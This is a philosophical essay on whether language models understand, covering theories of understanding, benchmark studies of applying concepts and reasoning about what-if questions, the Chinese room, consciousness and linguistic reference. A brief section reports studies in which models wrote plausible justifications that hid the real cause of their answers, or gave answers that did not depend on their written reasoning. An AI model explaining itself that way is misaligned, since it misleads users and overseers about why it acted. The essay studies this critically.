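Wei builds on an analysis in which understanding why φ takes two explanations. One, t₁, explains φ, and the other, t₂, explains why t₁ explains φ. The child has t₁ (the wiring) but not t₂ (a current through damaged insulation can heat wood until it burns). The missing t₂ can't be the whole difference, because the adult could tell it to her and she could repeat both sentences without being able to do anything more with them. She could collect any number of true explanations from other people and still not understand why any of them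 is true.

The philosopher Alison Hills therefore describes understanding-why as a set of abilities. Suppose that a clock runs slow (p) because heat has lengthened its pendulum (q). Someone who understands why can usually do six things:

- follow another person's explanation of why p
- explain it in her own words
- infer p from q
- identify q as the reason when she learns that p
- infer a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′
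- identify q′ as the reason when she learns that p′

A good memory might be enough for the first four, but the last two require her to handle cases nobody has explained to her.

James Woodward holds that a good explanation lets us answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up would not prevent one, so the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Stephen Grimm similarly describes understanding as grasping how one thing depends on another, which involves being able to anticipate how a change in one would affect the other.

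*Scientific understanding across disciplines* (De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an account that Henk de Regt developed from the way scientists work. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it using a theory that is intelligible to them, and the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence. One sign that a theory T is intelligible to scientists is that they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". Whether they can do this depends on their skills as well as on the theory. An astrophysicist's simulation may reproduce the light from a star torn apart by a black hole, for instance, but she doesn't understand the result until she sees how the simulation's assumptions lead to it.

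Daniel Wilkenfeld sees understanding as compression, meaning that a person who understands something has a compact representation from which she can work out the rest when needed. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats this as complementary to de Regt's idea, because a good chart both compresses data and lets people see roughly what to expect.

### Why a pendulum clock runs slow in summer

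A person can remember that pendulum clocks run slow in hot weather, or that steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, without connecting the two facts. Explaining why the clocks run slow requires connecting them. Heat lengthens the steel rod, a longer pendulum takes more time to swing, and the clock keeps time by counting swings.

To answer what-if questions with numbers, she also needs the formula for the period, which is the time a pendulum takes to swing there and back:

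T = 2π√(L/g)

Here L is the pendulum's length and g is the strength of gravity. A common type of clock has a period of two seconds, which requires a length of about 99.4 cm. If the room is 10°C warmer, the rod grows by 0.012%, or about 0.12 mm. The period depends on the square root of the length, so it grows by only half that percentage, 0.006%. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, and the clock loses about 5 of them. The same reasoning covers many other cases:

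| What if… | Then… |
|---|---|
| the rod were brass, which expands by 19 millionths per degree? | The clock would lose about 8 seconds a day |
| the weight on the end were twice as heavy? | Nothing would change, because mass isn't in the formula |
| the clock were on the Moon, where g is 1.62 m/s² and not 9.81? | It would advance only about 9¾ hours a day, but 10°C of warming would still lengthen each swing by 0.006% |
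| the weight were a jar of mercury? | The mercury would expand upwards and could cancel the effect of the longer rod |

In 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock from Paris to Cayenne, near the equator, where it lost about two and a half minutes a day. The main reason was that gravity is weaker near the equator. The tropical heat was at most a small part of the reason. A clock with a steel rod loses 5 seconds a day for every 10°C of warming, so the rod would have had to be nearly 300°C hotter than in Paris to account for the loss. A person who had only memorized "clocks run slow when it's hot" would have confidently given the wrong explanation.

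Someone who understands the formula can answer some of these questions without arithmetic. She can see, for example, that brass is worse than steel and that a heavier weight makes no difference. De Regt would take this as a sign that the theory is intelligible to her. The formula and a few expansion rates also replace a huge table of separate answers, which illustrates Wilkenfeld's point.

### A benchmark for scientific understanding

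Barman, Caron, De Regt and colleagues (2024) propose to measure these abilities in people and machines in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. In their view, an agent's degree of understanding depends on how complete its information about a phenomenon is, how well it can explain the phenomenon, and how many relevant what-if questions it can answer correctly. Testers would measure these with what-, why- and what-if questions. A what-if question might change a quantity within a theory, such as the stiffness of a spring, or introduce an event from outside the theory, such as the spring breaking.

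They also suggest making memorized answers less useful by keeping test answers off the internet and asking contrastive questions, such as why one patient recovered and another did not. The same fact can require different explanations depending on the contrast, so a stock explanation will often fail to answer the question.

Barman and colleagues deny that an agent needs a particular internal mechanism, mental representation or conscious experience to understand. Like Chen and his co-authors in *Nature*, they would judge a machine by its answers, as we judge students. They also deny that understanding requires a strictly true theory, because scientists understand a great deal through idealizations such as the pendulum formula, which assumes a weightless rod and small swings.

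Mario Krenn and his co-authors had proposed a different test in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*. A machine teaches a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions both. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the machine counts as understanding the theory. Barman and colleagues object that a teacher and student who were equally wrong would pass. They would test the student before and after the lesson, and test the teacher separately. The separate test is needed because a good textbook also raises students' scores, without understanding anything.

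The 2024 paper is a proposal and doesn't score any models. According to the notes to a November 2025 interview with de Regt on the podcast Brain Inspired, he and his colleagues have begun studying whether such a benchmark is possible. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this combination "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

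Mancoridis and colleagues begin by asking why exams work for people. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so correct answers to a few well-chosen questions can rule all of them out. They call such a set of questions a keystone.

The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A set S of strings is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on S but differs from it elsewhere. An exam designed for people is therefore guaranteed to test models' understanding only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

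To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then checked how often a model that had defined a concept correctly failed to use it:

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
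|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to get the first rate, so that a model that guessed, and got half of those questions right, would have a rate of 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three rates to undo this scaling. That seems mistaken, since Mancoridis and colleagues say they scaled only the classification results.

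The post's main objection is much better. Students often memorize a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept either. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such errors, but they support this with selected examples. The experiment didn't test people on the same tasks, so its results can't show how much larger the gap between defining and applying is in models than in people.

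Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition. This improved later performance only modestly. However, they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, and a model with a 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

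Their test for incoherence avoids some of these problems because it compares a model with itself. Each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in about 1.5%. A student who could define slant rhyme well but failed to recognize her own slant rhymes a third of the time would not understand the concept very well.

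In another procedure, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. About 33% of o3-mini's grades were wrong, compared with 23% of GPT-4o's. Mancoridis and colleagues call these rates a lower bound on potemkins. That claim is too strong, because an arithmetic slip would also count as a failure to understand the concept.

*KLEAR* (2026) adds evidence for the same conclusion, though it is not conclusive. It sorts questions from Korean benchmarks by how much they require a model to apply what it knows. Accuracy fell from 88.5% on questions that required a little application to 60.0% on those that required the most. Misapplied knowledge accounted for 21.1% of the errors on pure recall questions and 36.6% to 44.0% of the errors on the others. But the harder questions also required different knowledge, so the need to apply it may not be what made them harder.

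### Tests of causal and what-if reasoning

Someone can follow a process step by step without knowing which steps mattered. In *TempoBench* (2025), leading models got between 75.3% and 96.0% of steps right when they simulated how a system would behave, but they were much worse at identifying the conditions that caused a given result. Models without extended reasoning found about 94% of the causes, but only about 48% of the conditions they listed were causes. With extended reasoning, about 65% of the listed conditions were causes, but the models found only around half of the causes. In most errors, the models listed too many conditions. For Woodward, this is a failure of explanation, because a condition that made no difference to the result doesn't help explain it.

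Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, used much more open questions, such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" Their benchmark has 220 of these, on science, history, society and combinations of these subjects. Since each question has many reasonable answers, they graded how an answer got from the premise to its conclusions. GPT-5.4 broke each answer into claims, drew a graph of the causal links between them and checked whether the text supported each link. It also scored the answer against a list of requirements for that question. The final score is the average of the graph and requirements scores.

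GPT-5.5 did best, at 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11%. Four other models scored between 52% and 57%. In answers that scored below 60, every model's most common fault was a causal gap, where the answer mentioned a plausible consequence but didn't explain how it would come about. Some of these weak answers also reverted to how things work in the real world, including 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and at least 30% of every other model's.

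These scores are hard to interpret as measures of understanding. The first half of the score depends on whether the links are clear and consistent, not on whether they are true. The false explanation "Heat shortens the rod, so the clock runs fast" would do well on that half. Nobody graded answers written by people, so a score of 65% might be better or worse than a historian's. The judge model also came from the same company as the top-scoring model, although its final scores correlated fairly well with human ones (r = 0.83, compared with 0.94 between humans).

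*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) separates correct prediction from correct explanation more sharply. AI systems had to discover laws in simulated worlds where the familiar laws of physics don't hold. In five trials with an unfamiliar law of drag, every system made accurate predictions, but only one found the correct exponent. In five trials with altered gravity, four found roughly the right exponent, 2.3 (Newton's is 2), but only one predicted well over a long period. Only 22 of 60 planned trials had produced gradable records, so these figures don't show how common either failure is. Still, the drag trials show that accurate predictions can come from a wrong law, which is likely to fail on what-if questions outside the range of the data.

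### Does written reasoning show how a model got its answer?

A reasoning model's written working can look like a record of how it understood the problem. Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with small transformers they trained to find routes through mazes. The training examples showed the steps of a standard search algorithm, followed by the route, so a program could check the steps and the route separately.

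The trained models often produced a correct route after invalid steps. Stechly and colleagues then trained models on steps from unrelated mazes. These models did about as well as the others, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. So the extra text can help a model reach the right answer even when that text makes no sense as reasoning about the problem. The models were tiny compared with an assistant, and the result doesn't show that an assistant's reasoning steps are usually invalid.

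Large models can also give misleading reasons for their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

People do something similar. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. The shoppers were wrong about why they chose as they did, but it would be odd to conclude that they didn't understand anything about stockings.

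The same distinction applies to models. "The rod expands, so each swing takes longer" correctly explains the clock, whether or not it describes how the model produced its answer. If the model can also answer what-if questions about brass rods and trips to Cayenne, it has the abilities on Hills's list. Invalid working is a different kind of failure because the explanation of the subject is wrong. A correct answer that follows it doesn't show that the model can explain anything.

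Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and checked whether the answers changed. On some tasks the answer usually depended on the reasoning, but on others the model gave the same answer almost regardless of what it had written.

### Could memorized explanations be enough?

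If understanding is an ability, a system that merely stored enough explanations of the clock might seem to understand it. Blockhead raises the same problem, with stored conversations instead of stored exam answers.

In practice, a store of answers quickly becomes too large. Covering 20 materials for the rod, 1,000 lengths, 100 changes of temperature and 100 strengths of gravity would take 200 million answers for one short formula, and adding friction or air pressure would multiply that number. A system that answers correctly across this range is almost certainly doing more than looking answers up.

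But a real test has only a few hundred questions, and a model may have seen most of them or something close. One way to detect this is to check whether the model can also answer the prerequisites of the questions it gets right. For example, a model that can do 3 × 3 but not 3 + 3 has probably memorized the product. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) proposes measuring, for each question a model gets right, the share of prerequisite questions it also gets right. If the model has mastered the subject, this share should be close to 1.

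That still leaves the case of an imaginary store of answers with no limit on its size. Since Barman and colleagues hold that internal mechanisms don't matter, they seem committed to saying that the store would understand. They point out that there is no obvious reason understanding has to work as it does in human brains. That's a good reply to someone who thinks understanding requires neurons, but the objection to the store is that nothing connects its answers. If someone corrected an error in the entry for a steel rod at 10°C, the same error would remain in the entry for 11°C.

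Wilkenfeld can explain what the store lacks, which is compression. On this view, understanding depends partly on what is inside a system, so behaviour alone can't settle whether the system understands. But compression isn't enough either. Wei considers an investigator who can say only that lightning, arson, a campfire or a power line caused a forest fire. The explanation is short and covers every case, but it doesn't identify what would have prevented this fire. A useful compression has to keep the information needed to answer what-if questions.

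Neural networks sometimes move from memorizing cases to using a compact rule during training. Beckmann and Queloz describe grokking, in which a network at first does well only on its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to get new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time. They regard discovering such rules as the highest of their tiers of understanding, but stress that networks keep using memorized facts and shortcuts as well. A model might therefore work out the effect of a brass rod from the formula but repeat the answer about mercury from a web page on clocks, and a reader could not tell from the text which answer it had worked out.

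## Whether understanding requires consciousness

The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in 1994 that there is an experience of understanding beyond the experience of hearing sounds. In his example, Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listen to the same news broadcast in French. The same sounds reach their ears, but Jacques hears what the newsreader is saying, while Jack hears only a stream of foreign speech.

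Some philosophers go further and hold that real understanding consists at least partly in conscious experience. If they are right, even a perfect explanation of the pendulum clock wouldn't show that a system understands the clock. The example of Jack and Jacques doesn't establish their view. Jacques can also answer questions about the news and Jack can't, so the difference in experience might merely accompany the difference in ability.

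### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) described someone who behaves as if he understands but doesn't. He was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate it, but such a program could answer "no" because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

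Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules specify which Chinese characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming characters stories and questions, and they call the characters he passes out answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands the English stories and not the Chinese ones.

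Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since he could run any program and still not understand a word of Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

1. If "strong AI" is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
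3. So strong AI is false.

Bender and Koller's octopus fails because he has no access to the islands, but access wouldn't help the man in Searle's room. Searle considers putting the room inside a robot, with some of the symbols coming from a camera and others moving the robot's arms. The man would still only be matching symbols. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't cover current assistants, because they are trained on images and receive further training, but Searle's still applies to them. Searle thought that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as brains would understand too.

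The most common objection, the systems reply, is that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he didn't understand Chinese, it couldn't either.

That inference is invalid, because a part can have an ability that the whole person lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's example of brain modules that solve tensor equations so that a person can catch a cricket ball, although most cricketers couldn't solve such equations themselves. David Cole adds that people outside the room could ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle or express his beliefs. Any mind in the room that understood Chinese would be different from Searle's,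 so his ignorance of the language doesn't show that no such mind exists.

But the reply doesn't show that the system understands, either. Searle points out that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

The room is also misleading about the scale of a language model. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to produce each token. At one operation a second, the man would need about 4,400 years for a single token. This doesn't refute the argument, but few people have reliable intuitions about what such a process could produce.

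### From meaning to consciousness

The man in Searle's Chinese room is conscious throughout, but he has no idea what the characters are about. Searle's 1980 argument concerned this "aboutness", which philosophers call intentionality. Searle later described the argument as showing that a program isn't sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia rightly notes that the original argument doesn't directly support the claim about consciousness.

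Searle (1990) argued in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* that an unconscious state can have content of its own only if it could in principle become conscious. He called this the Connection Principle. His reason is that mental states represent things under particular aspects. For instance, someone who has never heard of H₂O can want water without wanting H₂O. Searle thinks we have no notion of a state having such content in itself except in terms of its accessibility to consciousness.

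Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, reply that Searle takes potential consciousness to be what separates real content from the fake kind only because he can't think of anything else that would. Inferential role is one other candidate. It can account for how a person who draws different conclusions from "this is water" and "this is H₂O" represents the same liquid in two ways. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether states that can never become conscious count as "mental", a label that matters much less to them than to Searle.

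Theories of phenomenal intentionality similarly hold that consciousness is the source of all content that doesn't depend on someone's interpretation. If a language model has no experience, these theories imply that its sentence "The hamburger was burned" has meaning only because people give it one. A state inside the model that reliably tracked which trams were running would have no content of its own, however much the model relied on it. This conflicts with the view of Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think that training can give such a state the function of tracking the world, and with Ryan Simonelli's 2026 proposal that a system could grasp concepts without being sentient.

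The disagreement is about what determines the content of a representation. A history of training leaves some content undetermined. For example, a frog's brain state might represent flies, or it might represent flies-or-bees. But it is no clearer how consciousness would determine the content, since a fly and a convincing imitation could give an observer exactly the same experience.

### Grasping as conscious thought

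The most detailed case for tying understanding to experience, Bourget's *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2015), starts with the difference between believing something and grasping it. Bourget recalls learning at school that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth. He believed it at once, but grasped it better after picturing a basketball next to an apple seed. Similarly, someone can check every step of a proof, and know from a trusted source that it is valid, before seeing how the conclusion follows.

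Bourget proposes that to grasp a proposition at a given moment is to have a conscious experience with that proposition as its content. People also grasp things while asleep, in the sense that they are disposed to have the right experience when they need it. His main target is the inferential theory, on which grasping a thought is a matter of what one can infer from it and do with it. He has several arguments against that theory:

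- A scientist who has never seen colour could draw more conclusions about red than most sighted people can, yet she doesn't grasp what red is.
- Someone who looks at a shape grasps it perfectly, even if she can infer hardly anything about it.
- Every proposition has infinitely many consequences and a brain can draw only finitely many, so measuring grasp by the proportion a person can infer would give everyone a score of zero.

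The third argument works only against a crude version of the theory. Hills, in her list of abilities, and Barman and colleagues, in their benchmark, judge understanding by whether someone can handle the relevant cases, not by what share of all consequences she can draw. The colour case is much stronger, and McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, endorses Bourget's arguments that grasping is phenomenal rather than inferential. But colour is unusual because redness is so closely tied to how red things look. It would take a separate argument to show that grasping a contract or a sorting algorithm is like grasping red.

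Bourget's own account of large numbers makes his theory hard to use against machines. The Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. He can calculate with this figure, but he says he doesn't really grasp it, because his conscious thoughts would be the same if the numeral stood for a volume ten times larger. In his view, people mostly handle large numbers by using symbols and rules, which let them imitate a thinker who grasped the numbers themselves. In this respect, an astronomer is much like the man in the Chinese room. Yet we ordinarily say that astronomers understand the Sun. Either we are wrong about that, or understanding a subject requires much less conscious grasp than the argument against language models assumes.

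### The argument and its premises

Put together, the case against language models runs like this:

1. Understanding something requires grasping it.
2. Grasping something requires having, or being able to have, a conscious experience of it.
3. Language models can't have conscious experiences.
4. So language models don't understand anything.

Someone who thinks understanding is a set of abilities will reject the first premise if "grasping" means more than those abilities, and the example of the astronomer gives her a reason to. Nobody has established the third premise, that language models aren't conscious. In 2023 David Chalmers judged it "somewhat unlikely" that the models of the time were conscious, but he took seriously the possibility that their successors might be. In 2026 researchers reported a workspace-like set of representations in a language model, but this would bear on the question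 only if a workspace theory of consciousness is true. The Chinese room can't support the premise, because the man's lack of an experience doesn't show that the whole system lacks it.

Experiments on people provide evidence against the second premise. In 1998 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked participants to decide whether a number was larger or smaller than five. Just before each number, a computer flashed another one for 43 milliseconds between strings of random letters, so that participants couldn't see it. They responded faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five as the visible one. A later experiment found the same effect with hidden numbers that participants had never responded to, so participants probably hadn't just learned to link a shape with a button. Their brains had apparently processed what the hidden numbers meant.

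Evidence that people can comprehend whole sentences without awareness is much weaker. Some researchers reported such comprehension in 2012, but Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues looked for it in 2018 and didn't find it. Recognizing that a numeral stands for a number above five is also a very small part of understanding arithmetic.

A night's sleep can help people solve larger problems. In 2004 Ullrich Wagner and colleagues trained people to transform strings of digits step by step, without telling them that a hidden pattern revealed the final answer at the second step. Eight hours later, 13 of the 22 people who had slept discovered the shortcut, compared with 5 of the 22 who had stayed awake all night. Sleep without the earlier training didn't help. The participants' brains had evidently done something useful with the problem during sleep, but they were awake when they saw the solution. This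 is evidence against the idea that people need consciousness at every stage of reaching an insight, but not against Bourget's claim about having an insight.

Block holds that thought, reasoning, memory and decision can all occur unconsciously. Even Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, accepts that people seem to interpret speech through processes they don't experience. Jacques, for example, doesn't consciously work out the grammar of the broadcast. Strawson still reserves the word "mental" for beings that have experiences, but acknowledges that this is an intuition rather than an argument. A defender of the second premise can add that all the people in these experiments were capable of consciousness. The results show that some processing of meaning happens without experience, but they don't show that it could happen in something that has never had experiences.

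### How reliable is the feeling of understanding?

Rozenblit and Keil's experiments on zips and other devices showed that people can feel they understand something when they don't. Participants rated their understanding from one to seven, then rated it again after writing step-by-step explanations of some of the devices. They gave another rating after answering a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards.

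Participants' lowered ratings rose after they read an expert's explanation, so the exercise hadn't simply made them gloomy about their abilities. Ratings fell much less, if at all, when the subject was national capitals, film plots or procedures such as cooking a dish. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

The opposite failure may also be possible. *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025) suggests that consciousness might still seem mysterious after scientists have a good theory of it.

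Bourget can fairly answer that such findings don't refute his theory. He holds that grasping how a lock works means having an experience whose content is how the lock works, which is different from feeling that one understands locks. But he also thinks that most of the conscious experiences involved in thought probably go unnoticed. If the feeling of understanding is unreliable and the real experience is often hidden, people can't easily tell by introspection whether they grasp something. They have to try explaining it, which is also how one would test a machine.

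### Three claims about consciousness

"Understanding requires consciousness" can mean that consciousness is part of understanding, or only that a system needs consciousness to acquire understanding. People sometimes confuse these claims with a weaker one, that understanding and consciousness usually occur together in humans. These claims have very different consequences for a language model, given that nobody knows whether it is conscious.

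| Claim | What follows for a system whose consciousness is unknown |
|---|---|
| Consciousness is part of understanding | Nobody knows whether it understands. It can't be more likely to understand than to be conscious, whatever its test scores. |
| Consciousness is needed to acquire understanding | It might understand without being conscious now, if it was conscious during training or could inherit the results of someone else's conscious thought. |
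| Consciousness usually accompanies understanding in people | It might understand whether or not it is conscious, and tests of its abilities and internal workings are the right evidence. |

The claim about acquisition is less of an obstacle for language models than it looks, because they learn from text that conscious people wrote. Gopnik and Farrell's comparison of the models with libraries casts doubt on whether understanding can pass from writer to model in this way, but they don't base that doubt on consciousness.

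Consciousness may be part of understanding or may only accompany it, and studies of people can't easily show which. In either case, someone who understands French will usually experience it differently from someone who doesn't. The best evidence would come from a system that had all the abilities associated with understanding and definitely no experience, but people would still disagree about whether it understood.

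### What would conscious grasp add?

Many people take an intermediate position, that a model may have functional understanding (the relevant abilities and internal organization) but lack phenomenal grasp. Human understanding may divide in a similar way. Brogaard (2024) distinguishes experiential understanding of an utterance from belief-based understanding. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, uses "Intelligent", capitalized, to cover thinking and understanding, and leaves out phenomenal consciousness for the time being. He recalls that Alan Turing compared his test to an oral exam, which can reveal whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". The difference such an exam detects is a difference in functional understanding.

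Whether anyone could detect the phenomenal part of understanding depends on whether it has effects. Bourget thinks it does. In one of his examples, Jane has smoked for over fifteen years and is fully informed about the dangers. Then a colleague who smokes gets lung cancer, and Jane grasps what she already believed and quits. If conscious grasp generally has effects like this, a researcher could look for them in a model, for example by checking whether an assistant that warns users against running unknown code runs such code itself. But developers might be able to train this inconsistency away without creating any experience, so passing the test would be weak evidence of consciousness. If conscious grasp has no effects of its own, no outside test could detect it, and it couldn't explain why Jane quit.

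Whether a system has experiences could matter even if nobody can detect them. It matters a great deal for how people ought to treat the system, but that would be true even if experiences had nothing to do with understanding. For many practical purposes, such as repairing a clock, a correct explanation that holds up in new cases is all anyone needs, and someone who still denies that the system understands may be disagreeing only about the word. It is different when a grieving woman says that nobody understands what she is going through. A friend who could predict everything she will say and do, but had never felt anything, would lack something she cares about.

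## Whether a model's words refer and its outputs are speech acts

Words can mean something even when whatever produced them has no mind. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, though the photocopier understands nothing. Grindrod (2023), a philosopher of language, therefore separates the question of whether ChatGPT uses words meaningfully from the question of whether it is conscious, has beliefs or understands what it writes. He assumes that it has no consciousness, beliefs or understanding, but thinks it might still use words meaningfully.

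One question is whether a model's words refer, meaning that they stand for particular things. Another is whether a model performs speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as asserting, asking and promising. A model's words could refer to Shakespeare without the model asserting anything about him.

### Referring to things one knows nothing about

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) compares two cases. In one, ants at a picnic leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to someone. He has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong, because Gödel proved this. Luke still says something false about Peano, whereas the ants' trail isn't about anyone.

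Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel, so that belief can't connect his word to Peano. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a chain of use makes the connection. Some people start calling a man "Peano", others pick up the name from them, and the chain eventually reaches the article and Luke.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case about words for kinds of things. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. Putnam also imagined a planet with a liquid that seems exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people there could have had the same beliefs about their "water" as people on Earth had about ours, yet they would have been referring to a different liquid. The view that reference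 depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head is called externalism.

Now suppose a language model learns from the article Luke read and outputs the same sentence. Bender and Koller would say the model has received only form. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people have used this form to refer to things, and that this history can connect the model's word to Peano even if the model has no access to that history. On their view, reference depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

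They leave that question open but offer a thought experiment in the model's favour. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen of text. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably accept that he had joined our speech community and that his words referred to things. But Izzy also wants to get out, and people may count him as a speaker because of that desire rather than his fluency.

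Even if models inherit reference, that is little evidence that they understand. Bender and Koller argue that a learner can't work out from text alone what words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word can refer even if its user hasn't worked this out. Both claims could be true, since the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though he has no idea what a coconut is.

### Does borrowing a name take an intention?

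Kripke's chain requires that a speaker who borrows a name intend to use it as the people she got it from do. If she hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark, her use of it doesn't refer to the emperor. If models have no intentions, the chain seems to break when it reaches them.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community. They don't claim that models have even this modest kind of intention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack it. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes something in a window for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something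 false, even though the sentence would be true if "bat" meant the sports equipment. They conclude that her intention helps determine what "bat" meant, and that if a model has no such intention, nothing determines what its word "bat" means.

They add that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the initial vector. Once attention has revised it, the model's internal activity can distinguish the two meanings. This argument against intentions therefore fails, although a difference in activity isn't necessarily an intention.

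Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think a speaker's intention doesn't settle what words mean even when the speaker is human. They imagine a doctor who points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." He intends Mary to get it at six o'clock. But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago, at four. The nurse does what he said if she gives Jane the medication at seven, even though he meant something else.

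People also use words they didn't intend, as when someone says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". According to psychologists' models of speech, the thought of a racket activates several related words, and the speaker says the most active one. On Stone and Stojnić's account, the word a speaker has used is the one this process selected, and its meaning comes from its history. They think a language model can meet these conditions without intending anything.

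The examples of Sita and the doctor are compatible if intentions determine only what context and convention leave open. A model's "bat" might then be indeterminate in an isolated sentence, but "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would mean what it usually means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would disagree. They point out that any string could mean different things in different possible languages, as "boot" already does in Canada and Britain. In their view, only a speaker's attitudes can determine which language she is using. But the history of a model's words could also determine which language it is using, since the words came from English text and not from a merely possible language.

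Other philosophers have proposed ways around Kripke's condition. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build models to continue using words the way people use them, and this keeps the chain intact much as the intention would. Jessica Pepp argues that reference doesn't require the intention. Emma Borg accepts that a model's sentences have content inherited from human language, but denies that the model has original intentionality, which is content that doesn't derive from anyone else's.

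### Copies and new names

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) develops Gopnik's comparison of models with libraries into a theory of meaning called bibliotechnism. On this theory, a model's words get their meaning only from the human text they derive from, as the words on a photocopy get theirs from the original. If a page fell out of a biography of Shakespeare and a faulty photocopier copied it by accident, the copy would still be about him.

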